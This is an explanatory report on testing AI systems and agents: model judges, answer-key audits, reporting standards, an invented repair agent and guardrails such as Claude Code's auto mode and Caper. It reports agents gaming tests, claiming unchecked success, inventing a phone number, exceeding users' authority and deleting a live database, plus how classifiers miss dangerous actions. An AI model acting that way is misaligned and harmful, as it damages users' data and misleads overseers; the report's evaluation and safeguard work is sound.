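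A contradiction proves an error, but consistent answers can all be wrong. People who use consistency as a checker also treat agreement as evidence that an answer is right. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this assumption on 200 questions from each of four sets of finance questions. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each question in its original form and in groups of three variants. Some variants reordered the options, some reworded or translated the question, and some added irrelevant text. The table counts an answer as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a measure of agreement between the versions, where 1 means all the answers were identical.

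| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often as consistent ones, so checking consistency helps identify errors. Keeping only the consistent answers cuts the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But 60% of the wrong answers were consistent, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version, so a stricter consistency threshold removes few of them.

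This filter accepts 92.5% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If 5% of a set of claims were right, only 7.5% of the claims it accepted would be right. The acceptance rates come from finance questions that the models mostly answered correctly, so they may differ for open problems. The filter would have to be far better on those problems to be of much use.

Asking a second company's model is a limited check, because the two models tend to get the same questions wrong. Of the 4,264 items that both models answered, both were wrong on 282, about six times the 45 or so expected if their errors were independent. (Zhang and colleagues give a ratio of 3.54, which counts only the 159 shared errors that were also consistent.) Some of the overlap reflects hard questions, and a few answers may have been marked wrong because of faults in the answer key, although three of the four sets consist of professionally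 validated exam questions. Whatever the cause, a vote between the two models would not have caught these errors.

### Models as judges

A model judge scores another model's output against written criteria. With an answer key, it can be very accurate, as McFadyen and colleagues found on Humanity's Last Exam. Without a key, the judge has to come up with the answer itself. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 1,200 model responses to business and finance questions, in which judges without a key agreed with experts mainly on questions that the judges could answer correctly. Judges without a key are therefore least reliable on the questions that people most need them to check.

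Judges can also be biased. They tend to favour their own writing, or text that resembles it, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict in side-by-side comparisons. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a series of checks to weed out poor judges before experts spend time on them. They look for missing or constant scores, compare each judge with the others, test whether judges favour their own model family, and see whether the final choice depends on the judge. In a trial with a dental hygiene tutor, the checks exposed answers that had been cut off and a judge that reported hallucinations no other judge reported. The researchers have not yet done the last step, comparing the judges with experts. They stress that judges can agree and still be wrong, so passing the earlier checks doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

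For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior specialists about how they assess an answer, turned the interviews into written standards, and had other experts label examples by those standards. They then adjusted a model that judges answers to match the experts' labels as closely as possible. On AI answers about the news, the finished judge scored 0.81 and 0.97 on two measures of source quality and 0.86 on neutrality. These scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds. An ordinary frontier model did substantially worse on source quality, even after repeated changes to its prompt.

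Several of the authors work for Forum AI, which sells such evaluations, so an independent test would be welcome. The method lets a judge apply the experts' standards to thousands of answers they have no time to read, but it can't show that the judge is right about answers the experts would misjudge.

The choice of judge matters when Anthropic measures its own research. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, and said that its own models had made the ratings. Random grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large increase. The 26% figure itself is harder to trust, because a Claude model may give too much credit to work that resembles its own, and because leading a project is a matter of degree. Outside researchers could check the figure by rating a sample of the same work without seeing the models'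 ratings.

A judge's rejection can be just as hard to interpret. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results in OpenAI's collection, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". The verdict alone doesn't show whether the unreleased model's proof was wrong or GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, failed to follow it.

### Correcting the key before scoring

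Another approach is to let the system under test challenge the answer key. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a method of this kind, called audit-then-score, for checking claims in long research reports. The researchers needed it because even specialists often misjudge such claims. They recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from reports in their own fields, including some claims whose answers the researchers already knew. The specialists got only 60.8% of those right. One sentence in a report can draw on several papers, and checking it takes a lot of reading and sustained attention.

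Experts first give each claim a verdict with a written reason, and these verdicts form the answer key. An AI fact-checker then assesses the same claims and must submit evidence and a reason wherever it disagrees with the key. An auditor, who can be one of the experts, compares the two arguments and revises the key if the fact-checker's is stronger. The researchers score the fact-checker only after this audit.

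After the first round of labels and three rounds of audits, accuracy on the known claims had risen to 90.9%. *DeepFact* (2026), the paper that introduced the method, reports that the work took more than 400 expert-hours. The three audits accounted for about a third of that, so they took less effort than producing the first labels. The gain may come partly from looking at the claims again and partly from having the AI's evidence.

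An auditor sees only the claims on which the fact-checker disputes the answer key. If the first key is wrong on 39% of the claims and the fact-checker makes the same mistake on a quarter of these, about 10% of the key stays wrong and unreviewed. The procedure can also favour the fact-checker, because the key gradually comes to reflect how the fact-checker reads the evidence. Amazon's fact-checker scored 83.4% on the benchmark it had helped to correct, against 69.1% for the best earlier system for research reports that the team mentions, and some of that lead could come from this effect. To limit the effect, *DeepFact* schedules a new expert review whenever revisions exceed 5% of the verdicts.

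### Giving people AI help

The auditors did better than the same experts working alone. Amplified oversight is meant to produce this kind of improvement by using AI to help people evaluate outputs they could not judge well by themselves.

In critique, a model lists possible flaws in an answer and a person checks each one. This can save a lot of work, because someone who could not find a gap on page 80 of a proof may be able to confirm it once a model points it out. If the model finds nothing, the person has learned little, because a critic that lacks the necessary knowledge would also find nothing. Critics also raise false alarms, as the critic in Gringras's experiments did on questions about bias.

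In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. Debate works if a false claim is easier to attack than to defend, because the honest side can then lead the judge to a step the judge can check. The audits resemble a short written debate between the key and its challenger, and their 30-point improvement is encouraging. But the auditors were specialists who could look at the evidence, so the result does not show that a layperson could judge a debate about particle physics.

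People's tendency to believe persuasive falsehoods is a serious worry. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants hardly noticed when an AI made false claims. They had no opposing AI to point the claims out, so debate might fix this problem. But it can't if both debaters make the same error, which seems likely to happen fairly often, given the errors that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.5 share.

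People and models can also divide the checking between them. Suppose a model judge is confident about 70% of answers and right on 90% of those, but right on only half of the rest. Suppose also that a person is right on 75% of all answers. The model alone is right 78% of the time. If the person judges the answers the model is unsure about, the two together are right 85.5% of the time. The gain disappears if the model is often confidently wrong, if the answers it is unsure about are also harder for people, or if the person just defers to the model.

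### Which check suits which output?

These checks work best in combination, provided they fail for different reasons. A Lean proof combined with a specialist's reading of the formal statement is therefore a stronger check than two similar model judges.

| Output | Most useful check | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem that someone can state in Lean | Formal proof, with a specialist reading the statement | A statement that differs subtly from the question |
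| Proof written only in prose | Specialists, helped by model critiques | A gap that neither the specialists nor the model notices |
| Computer program | Running it on tests the agent has not seen | Untested inputs, faulty tests, tricks that satisfy the grader |
| Scientific prediction | Experiment | A wrong explanation for a correct prediction |
| Long research report | Experts auditing disputed claims | Errors that the key and the challenger share, important omissions |
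| Large numbers of answers that experts could judge | Model judge calibrated against those experts | Mistakes the experts would make, favouritism towards similar models |
| Forecast or advice whose results arrive years later | Search for contradictions | Any error the system makes consistently |

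## How should a whole system be tested and reported?

Different questions about a system need different tests. Suppose a company sells Patchwork, an agent that repairs security bugs in customers' websites. (Patchwork and all its results are invented.) A customer wants to know how often it fixes a bug without breaking the site. A government may want to know whether the model inside Patchwork could break into websites if somebody did everything possible to improve its performance. The police may want to know what a criminal with $5,000 and no special training could do with that model.

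| Claim | Harness and tools | Budget | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the model could do at best | The strongest that evaluators can find or build | Raised until the score stops rising | Off |
| How one product behaves | The customer's version | The product's normal limit | On |
| What a given actor could achieve | Whatever that actor could get or build | What the actor could pay | On, unless the actor could get around them |

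*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance from nine countries and the European Union. It starts with the purpose of an evaluation because every later decision depends on that purpose. Under the guidance, evaluators comparing models should score every model in the same way but need not always use the same prompt. If a prompt suits one model and confuses another, the second model's score is a poor measure of what it could do.

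### How to run the test

Evaluators first have to decide what is part of the system. Singapore AISI advises them to access the system the way users do, and to reproduce its tools, filters, memory and past sessions without using live services. If an engineer approves each of Patchwork's repairs before it goes live, the engineer is part of the system. The company that runs the model is also part of it, because two providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or degrees of compression.

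A test of the product can use only the product's own harness, but a test of the model's ceiling needs several, because scores can change a lot between harnesses. Evaluators who adjust prompts and settings should do so on separate tasks from the ones they report. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 400 bugs, Patchwork's evaluators might use 4, 296 and 100.

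They then raise the budget. Suppose Patchwork fixes 61% of the bugs at $0.50 per attempt, 78% at $2, 84% at $8 and 85% at $32. The last fourfold increase added only one percentage point, so the curve has nearly flattened. Evaluators should run each budget separately, because an agent told it has $2 may plan differently from one told it has $32 and cut off at $2. METR makes this point in a July 2026 note on measures of ability, and adds that spending should include the cost of everything the agent uses, such as its experiments.

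Running each task several times shows how reliable the agent is. Over five runs per bug at $2, Patchwork averages 78%, but it fixes 91% of the bugs at least once and only 58% every time. As *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, a method can score well when any correct attempt counts and still be unreliable, so a report has to state which quantity the score estimates. Developers have not kept their scoring methods constant. According to the forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 answers for its o1 model on a mathematics competition and over 8 for o3. By GPT-5, it had apparently dropped the vote and added tools. Differences between those scores therefore don't reflect improvements in the models alone.

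Five runs on 100 bugs make 500 attempts, of which 110 failed. Suppose the evaluators read the failed trajectories and find 50 wrong repairs, 44 attempts in which the harness gave the agent the wrong location for a file, and 16 in which the agent reported success without running the tests. All 110 failures matter to a customer, because the customer's copy of Patchwork has the same harness fault. But the 44 are poor evidence about the most the model can do, so evaluators who want to measure that should repair the harness and run the test again on fresh tasks.

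Failures like these are common in real systems. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* (slavadubrov, 2026) summarises a study of more than 1,600 trajectories from seven multi-agent frameworks. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types, such as agents having vague roles, ignoring one another or declaring success without checking. Almost none of the types was simply a wrong answer from the model. *Model or Harness* lists 41 types of failure and assigns each to the connection between two components and to the side that needs repair. This makes a failed run more useful to engineers, although deciding which side is at fault takes judgement.

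Evaluators should also read successful trajectories, because an agent can pass by disabling a test or finding a leftover solution file.

Engineers should also check the grader. Suppose they recheck 50 of the repairs by Patchwork that it passed and 50 that it failed, and find that 2 of the passed repairs don't work and 5 of the failed ones were correct. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers the score only from 78% to about 77%. But a customer may care more that about 4% of the accepted repairs are bad. With a sample of only 50, engineers can't rule out a rate as high as 14%.

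A check can itself fail. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang and Qin (2026) looked for signs that agents had benefited from leaked benchmark answers. They compared their automatic scorer with human labels and could not establish that it was sensitive enough. For one of the two models, the scorer flagged two cases in a comparison with correct solutions, and both were false alarms. They reported that the check had failed and drew no conclusion about inflated scores.

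*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators who find faulty tasks publish the corrected score next to the raw one. Removing the flagged tasks raised the average score on all five benchmarks tested. Evaluators should set the rule for removing tasks before they see the results, because otherwise they may remove tasks that a system they favour failed.

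### How sure can evaluators be?

Patchwork's 78% has two margins of error. The 95% interval is about ±2.5 points for new runs on the same 100 bugs and about ±6.5 points for runs on other bugs of the same kind. Both figures assume a particular spread of success rates across the bugs. More runs on the same bugs shrink the first interval but do little to shrink the second; narrowing that one requires testing more bugs.

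The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws this distinction in AI 800-3, announced in its *New Report*. Executive Gov reports that NIST sees promise in generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate systems' ability and tasks' difficulty together. They also measure uncertainty more precisely if the evaluator specifies them correctly.

Small leads on a leaderboard are often weak evidence that one agent is better than another. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified each fix 396 of the 500 bugs, and that six more entries are within 14 bugs of them. To judge a 14-bug lead, you need to know how many bugs each agent fixes that the other doesn't. If those counts are 37 and 23, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 9% of the time between equally good agents. If they are 17 and 3, the figure is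 about 0.3%. The lead is 14 in both cases, so readers need the result for every task as well as the totals.

### A bare score and a full record

An advertisement might claim that "Patchwork fixes 78% of security bugs". The evaluators' record would look more like this.

| Item | Record |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | How often the product repairs a known security bug in a small shop's website |
| System | Patchwork 3.2 with its standard model, provider, tools and filters; nobody approves the repairs |
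| Environment | Copies of customers' websites, with no internet access |
| Tasks | 100 bugs kept apart from tuning, 5 runs each |
| Budget | Limit of $2 per run, average cost $1.50 |
| Average success | 78% (72–84% expected on similar bugs) |
| Reliability | 58% of bugs fixed in all five runs, 91% in at least one |
| Other budgets | 61% at $0.50, 84% at $8, 85% at $32 |
| Failed runs | 50 wrong repairs, 44 wrong file locations, 16 unchecked claims of success |
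| Serious harm | 3 of the wrong repairs deleted customer records |
| Grader | Test programs; engineers found 2 errors in 50 passes and 5 in 50 failures |
| Not tested | Large websites, users who try to mislead the agent |
| Valid until | Any change to the model, harness, tools or permissions |

The three deletions may matter more than everything else in the table. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to identify failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and to have developers fix them and test again. Even 500 new runs without a deletion would show only that the deletion rate is probably below 0.6%. For other results, the institute suggests comparing the system with its earlier versions, with people or with similar products, since few fields have an agreed pass mark.

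The last row commits the company to further testing. According to Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, the main purpose of a test suite is to make sure that a new prompt, a changed tool or a model upgrade has not broken anything. A small set of tests is enough to catch a large fault. If Patchwork used to fix 20 particular bugs every time, and an update cuts its success on each to 90%, one run of all 20 has an 88% chance of showing at least one failure.

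### What the reporting standards ask for

The position paper *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, would require part of this record. It attributes leading scores to systems that combine models, inference compute, tools and verifiers (components that check candidate answers). It provides a four-level hierarchy of inference complexity, a pilot audit of 26 leaderboard entries across 11 benchmarks, and a minimum reporting standard that normalizes scores for computation.

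The hierarchy would stop a leaderboard from listing a model's single answer and the output of a large assembly under one name. The audit found that undisclosed components were widespread among the 26 entries it examined. This supports the complaint, but the sample is too small to show how common the problem is across all leaderboards.

A report that normalizes scores for computation also has to state which tools the system had. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised GPT-5.5's score far more than parallel computation did.

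The paper abbreviates its standard as SCRP. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) defines a Standardized Compute-Reporting Protocol with the same abbreviation, which shows what such a standard can contain. It separates the computation of the model that writes answers, of any model that scores them and of other checks, and also records the elapsed time. For one task,

total computation ≈ 2 × P₁ × T₁ + 2 × P₂ × T₂ + C

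where P₁ and T₁ are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and of tokens for the model that writes the answers, P₂ and T₂ are the same for the model that scores them, and C is the cost of the other checks. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters writes 1 million tokens, and a judge with 70 billion parameters processes 200,000. The judge handles only a sixth of the tokens but accounts for 58% of the two models' computation. Outsiders can't do this calculation for most commercial models, because the developers keep the number of parameters secret. They can still report tokens, time and money.

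McFadyen and colleagues ask for the whole curve of scores against tokens, an explicit account of the protocol, and comparisons between generations of models across a wide range of matched budgets. Reporting all this would have prevented much of the confusion over token limits, but it doesn't show how an agent compares with a person.

METR divides measures of ability into agent-only and human-grounded measures. Agent-only measures, which need no human data, include the score at a fixed cost, the score at which further spending adds little, and the cost of reaching a fixed score. Human-grounded measures, such as a time horizon, compare the agent with people. Suppose it would cost $120 per bug for an engineer to match Patchwork's score of 78%. Patchwork costs $1.50 per bug on average, so it reaches the same score at one-eightieth of the cost.

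METR also describes an "expenditure horizon", the largest sum at which an agent still does at least as well as a person given the same money. If an engineer would need $500 per bug to reach 85% and would keep improving beyond that, Patchwork's horizon is $500, because its score has levelled off at 85%. Money is a natural unit for claims about what an actor could achieve, since a criminal can choose between hiring a hacker and running an agent. But measures that compare agents with people need expensive human data. Some also stop working once agents outperform people at every budget, because the person never overtakes the agent.

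Official guidance is more thorough on models than on agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary and draws NIST's attention to the Princeton researchers' work on the reliability of agents.

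The International Network's July guidance, which still links to the NIST draft, formally excludes tests of agents and the interpretation of results, but the Network expects many of its practices to carry over to agent tests. It asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, provider, settings, number of trials and state of the safeguards. It refers readers elsewhere for harness design, sandboxes and the reliability of agents. Singapore AISI's guide covers whole systems, but the institute acknowledges that results from testing them are hard to compare and that there are still no shared reporting standards.

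European law leaves the method open too. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that the EU AI Act requires some providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but gives little detail about what that means. They see a reason for this, since a detailed rule would soon be out of date. But this lack of detail also allows a developer to meet a duty to evaluate without publishing anything like Patchwork's record.

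### Tests in the real world

Some tasks are too long, messy or expensive to turn into a benchmark. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose giving an agent one or a few such tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers study the logs in detail rather than calculating an average score.

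In the first case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The model ran in OpenClaw, a harness for long tasks, and had its own computer and accounts. The researchers chose a simple app to test whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later.

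People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a harness crash. The fifth time, the agent could not find login details it had already received. After asking for help, it found a stored key and carried on. An automatic grader would probably have recorded a failure at that point, but the agent knew how to log in and had lost track of the details. A better memory might therefore fix the problem without a better model.

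The logs also showed a failure that was not visible from the outcome. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. Apple approved the app despite the invented number and a sound switch that did nothing. The researchers had told the agent that it was in a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number.

The run cost about $1,000, but the agent spent only $25 of that on building and submitting the app. It spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, it reorganised these checks unprompted and cut their cost from $35 an hour to $3. A reader who saw only the total would greatly overestimate the cost of submitting a second app.

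This kind of test is hard to repeat under the same conditions, because Apple can change its forms or its reviewers, and a later agent may find an account of the experiment online. One success is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still pass on a single attempt, so the result is compatible with almost any success rate above that. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't cleanly rank agents. The tests are more useful for early warning, because a single success is enough to show that something is possible. App stores, for instance, may soon have to deal with large numbers of apps submitted by agents.

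Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers state what the test measures, rehearse the run, watch the agent during it, record every human intervention, publish the logs and report the cost. Publishing the logs lets others check the researchers' account of the run, although it doesn't make the run repeatable.

### Are there too many systems to test?

A developer could object that nobody can test every system. Ten models, ten harnesses, ten sets of tools and five budgets make 5,000 combinations. Patchwork's test cost $750, so testing them all the same way would cost $3.75 million, and many would be out of date before the testing finished. The developer might therefore test each model once, with the best harness, a large budget and no safeguards. If the model can't do something dangerous even then, weaker systems built on it shouldn't be able to either.

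This is a sensible way to decide which models need closer attention. But even the strongest elicitation gives only a lower bound on what the model could do, because somebody may later build a better harness or spend more. The developer's argument needs an upper bound, which testing alone can't provide.

A safety margin is a practical substitute. Suppose a government is worried about models that can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and the best time horizon that evaluators can get from a new model is 8 hours. That fivefold gap would not have covered the effect of AISI's larger token budget, which raised its estimate of the horizon about sevenfold. With a sevenfold margin, the government would act when a model's measured horizon reached about 6 hours, so it would already act on this model.

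The right size for the margin is hard to determine. Past surprises are a guide, but a new tool could produce a bigger surprise, and a very wide margin would flag nearly every new model. The margin also shrinks as harnesses improve, so the result needs an expiry date.

Adding a margin to an ability estimate does not show how a product behaves. Even the strongest possible test of Patchwork's model might never reveal that Patchwork sometimes deletes customer records. To find such faults, evaluators have to test the product itself, but they don't need to test all 5,000 combinations. They can start from one standard system and change one component at a time, which takes 32 set-ups and costs about $24,000. This misses faults that appear only when two changes are combined, such as a long memory and permission to send email, so evaluators can spend some of the money they save on testing the pairs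 that look most dangerous.

Some components can also be tested without the model. If the database account that Patchwork uses has no permission to delete customer records, an evaluator can confirm this by sending deletion requests from that account. The result will still hold when the company changes the model, as long as the account's permissions stay the same and the agent has no other access to the database.

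## What can limit an agent's actions before they happen?

Suppose Patchwork, the invented repair agent, is fixing a login bug and asks to delete a database table called "customers_old". It mistakes the table for an unused copy, but the shop still uses it for refunds. A guardrail is a mechanism outside the model that allows, blocks or changes an action before it takes effect. Five kinds of guardrail could prevent this deletion: the permissions of Patchwork's account, isolation from the live database, a fixed rule, a second model that judges the request, and a person who has to approve it.

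### One request to delete a table

The database checks the permissions of the account that sent the request. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a NIST model in which an access decision depends on the requester, the action, its target and the environment. If Patchwork's account can edit rows but not delete tables, the deletion fails whatever the model's reasons are. But permissions don't depend on the purpose of a request. If Patchwork's job includes removing old tables, its account needs permission to delete them, and the same permission lets it delete the wrong one.

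Isolation limits the damage an agent can do without requiring anyone to evaluate each request. If Patchwork works on a copy of the site in a sandbox, it can delete the table there and the shop loses nothing. Ji, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which ran a system that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the company's test environment when it deleted the live database and its backups. Proper isolation would have prevented the agent from accessing either one.

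Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Sandboxes can also have flaws, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. And a sandbox doesn't protect the table if Patchwork writes a script that deletes it and an engineer installs that script on the live site.

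The harness could apply a fixed rule to the request itself, such as refusing any command that contains "DROP TABLE", the database instruction for deleting a table. This works even if the account has permission to delete tables, but only if the instruction appears in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which a user asks an agent to run "make migrate", a command that normally updates a database's structure. In this project it also deletes three tables, but the rule would not block it because the command does not contain "DROP TABLE".

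A model that reviews an agent's requested action can compare it with the conversation. It might flag a deletion if the user asked for a login fix and never mentioned deleting anything. But it has only the information its designers give it, and it can misjudge what the user wanted.

A person may know that the shop uses the table for refunds, even if nobody wrote this down. But a prompt that asks for approval of "make migrate" gives the person no more information than the rule has.

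### Rules that somebody has to write in advance

Permissions, isolation and fixed rules limit an agent's actions whatever the model does, as long as someone has configured them correctly. But an agent can break written instructions, such as the security rules that developers often put in a text file for a coding agent to read before it starts work.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines what share of these written rules the built-in controls of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, could enforce. An automated classifier estimated 16.6%, but human labelers confirmed only about 35% of its matches, so the true share is probably much lower. Permission patterns can block a particular command or folder, but they can't enforce a rule like "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains.

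*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares a written rules file with a gate that blocks forbidden requests. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps, while agents with a neutral file and no gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The study's preset analysis returned "no verdict" on every comparison, so these counts don't show how much the gate helps. A gate can still be useful, as in one run where an agent tried to purge a calendar with every credential it had found and the gate blocked it seven times.

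Wu and colleagues tested a rule-based system called CARE on two sets of tasks. CARE checks each command for dangerous syntax, file locations and origins, and refers unclear cases to a model. The first set, SABER, has 682 ordinary development requests that can lead to a specific harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. The second, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly destroys a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a false alarm.

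| Approval system | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden tools | Safe twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (mostly rules) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (a guardrail model) | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CARE prevented about a quarter of the harm on SABER but almost none of the harm from hidden tools. Caper, which Wu and colleagues built, did much better because it runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of an isolated container, runs the command there and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

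When the agent tried to run "make migrate", the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. Auto mode had allowed the original command.

A typical Caper decision took 3.2 seconds, plus about half a second for the sandbox. When the same model had to predict a command's effects from the files instead of observing them, harm from hidden tools was even lower, at 3.9%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Running the command first therefore helped mainly by letting the model approve harmless commands.

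The comparison favours Caper somewhat, because its developers also built YoloFS-Ext to test this kind of hidden harm. They ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier, so the results may differ from Anthropic's own version. Caper can undo only the changes made inside its container, so Patchwork would need a copy of the shop's database there to use it.

### Models that judge an agent's actions

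Learned guardrails are models that developers train or instruct to recognise dangerous behaviour. They can catch cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but they miss some dangerous actions and block some harmless ones.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a family of small guardrail models that classify whole trajectories as safe or unsafe. The paper's main test set, ATBench, has 503 safe trajectories and 497 unsafe ones. The 4-billion-parameter version caught 80.3% of the unsafe trajectories, and 69.2% of those it flagged were unsafe. These figures imply that it flagged about 35% of the safe ones. A variant caught 75.7% of the unsafe trajectories and flagged about 19% of the safe ones. LlamaGuard3-8B, an older guardrail model for classifying prompts and responses, caught only 3.8% of the unsafe trajectories.

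AgentDoG writes out its reasoning before each verdict, so a check with the 4-billion-parameter version takes about 8 to 10.5 seconds. Checking each of 200 actions would add roughly half an hour to a run. To avoid this delay, the developers check the trajectory once, just before the agent's final reply. On a benchmark of 260 cases, this reduced the share of unsafe replies from 41.9% to 26.9%. But a check at that point would come too late to stop Patchwork from deleting the table. The paper acknowledges this limit and recommends adding checks before selected tool calls.

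Claude Code's auto mode checks actions before they happen. Fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing files in the project. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving an action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, which might contain hidden instructions from an attacker. If Patchwork had just read in a file that the table was still in use, the classifier wouldn't receive that information.

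The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the classifier reviews it again, this time writing out its reasoning. Anthropic reports the following error rates.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate behind the 17% figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. If the user had asked Patchwork to "clean up the database", the classifier might treat that as consent to delete a table.

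*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (20%). Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits that never reached the classifier, but the classifier still let through 70% of the unauthorized actions that did reach it.

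The requests covered only four kinds of task, and a Claude model did the initial labelling, with human checks. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of the miss rate in everyday use, but 17% is probably too low when instructions are vague. Agents often guess in such cases. Ji, Zhang and colleagues gave five combinations of agent and model 2,208 prompts, most of them vague in some way. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than it should have. Signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely reduced the agents' willingness to act.

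### What false alarms cost

Even a low false-alarm rate can interrupt most long runs. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, 87% of 200-action runs will have at least one interruption (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, the figure is 55%. To interrupt only 5% of the runs, the guardrail could block no more than about one harmless action in 3,900. (If false alarms cluster in certain projects, they affect fewer runs, but each of those runs has more of them.)

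Dangerous actions may be so rare that most of the actions a classifier blocks are harmless. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a classifier with Anthropic's error rates would block about 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones in every 100,000.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens after the block. If Patchwork stops and waits for an engineer, many of its overnight repairs will be unfinished in the morning. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way to continue. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most false alarms lead to just one retry.

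People respond to frequent interruptions by paying less attention or turning the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts disabled. The announcement also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt in each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

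The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than someone guarding a live database. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product it tested. But the testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual prompts. Human approval therefore seems more useful for a few important decisions than for every command.

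Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### When two guardrails miss the same cases

A second guardrail, like a second checker of answers, helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two guardrails each miss 17% of dangerous actions, together they let through about 3% when their misses are independent, but still 17% when they miss the same ones. The second guardrail may also add false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 1% of actions, independently of the other, together they would interrupt 98% of 200-action runs.

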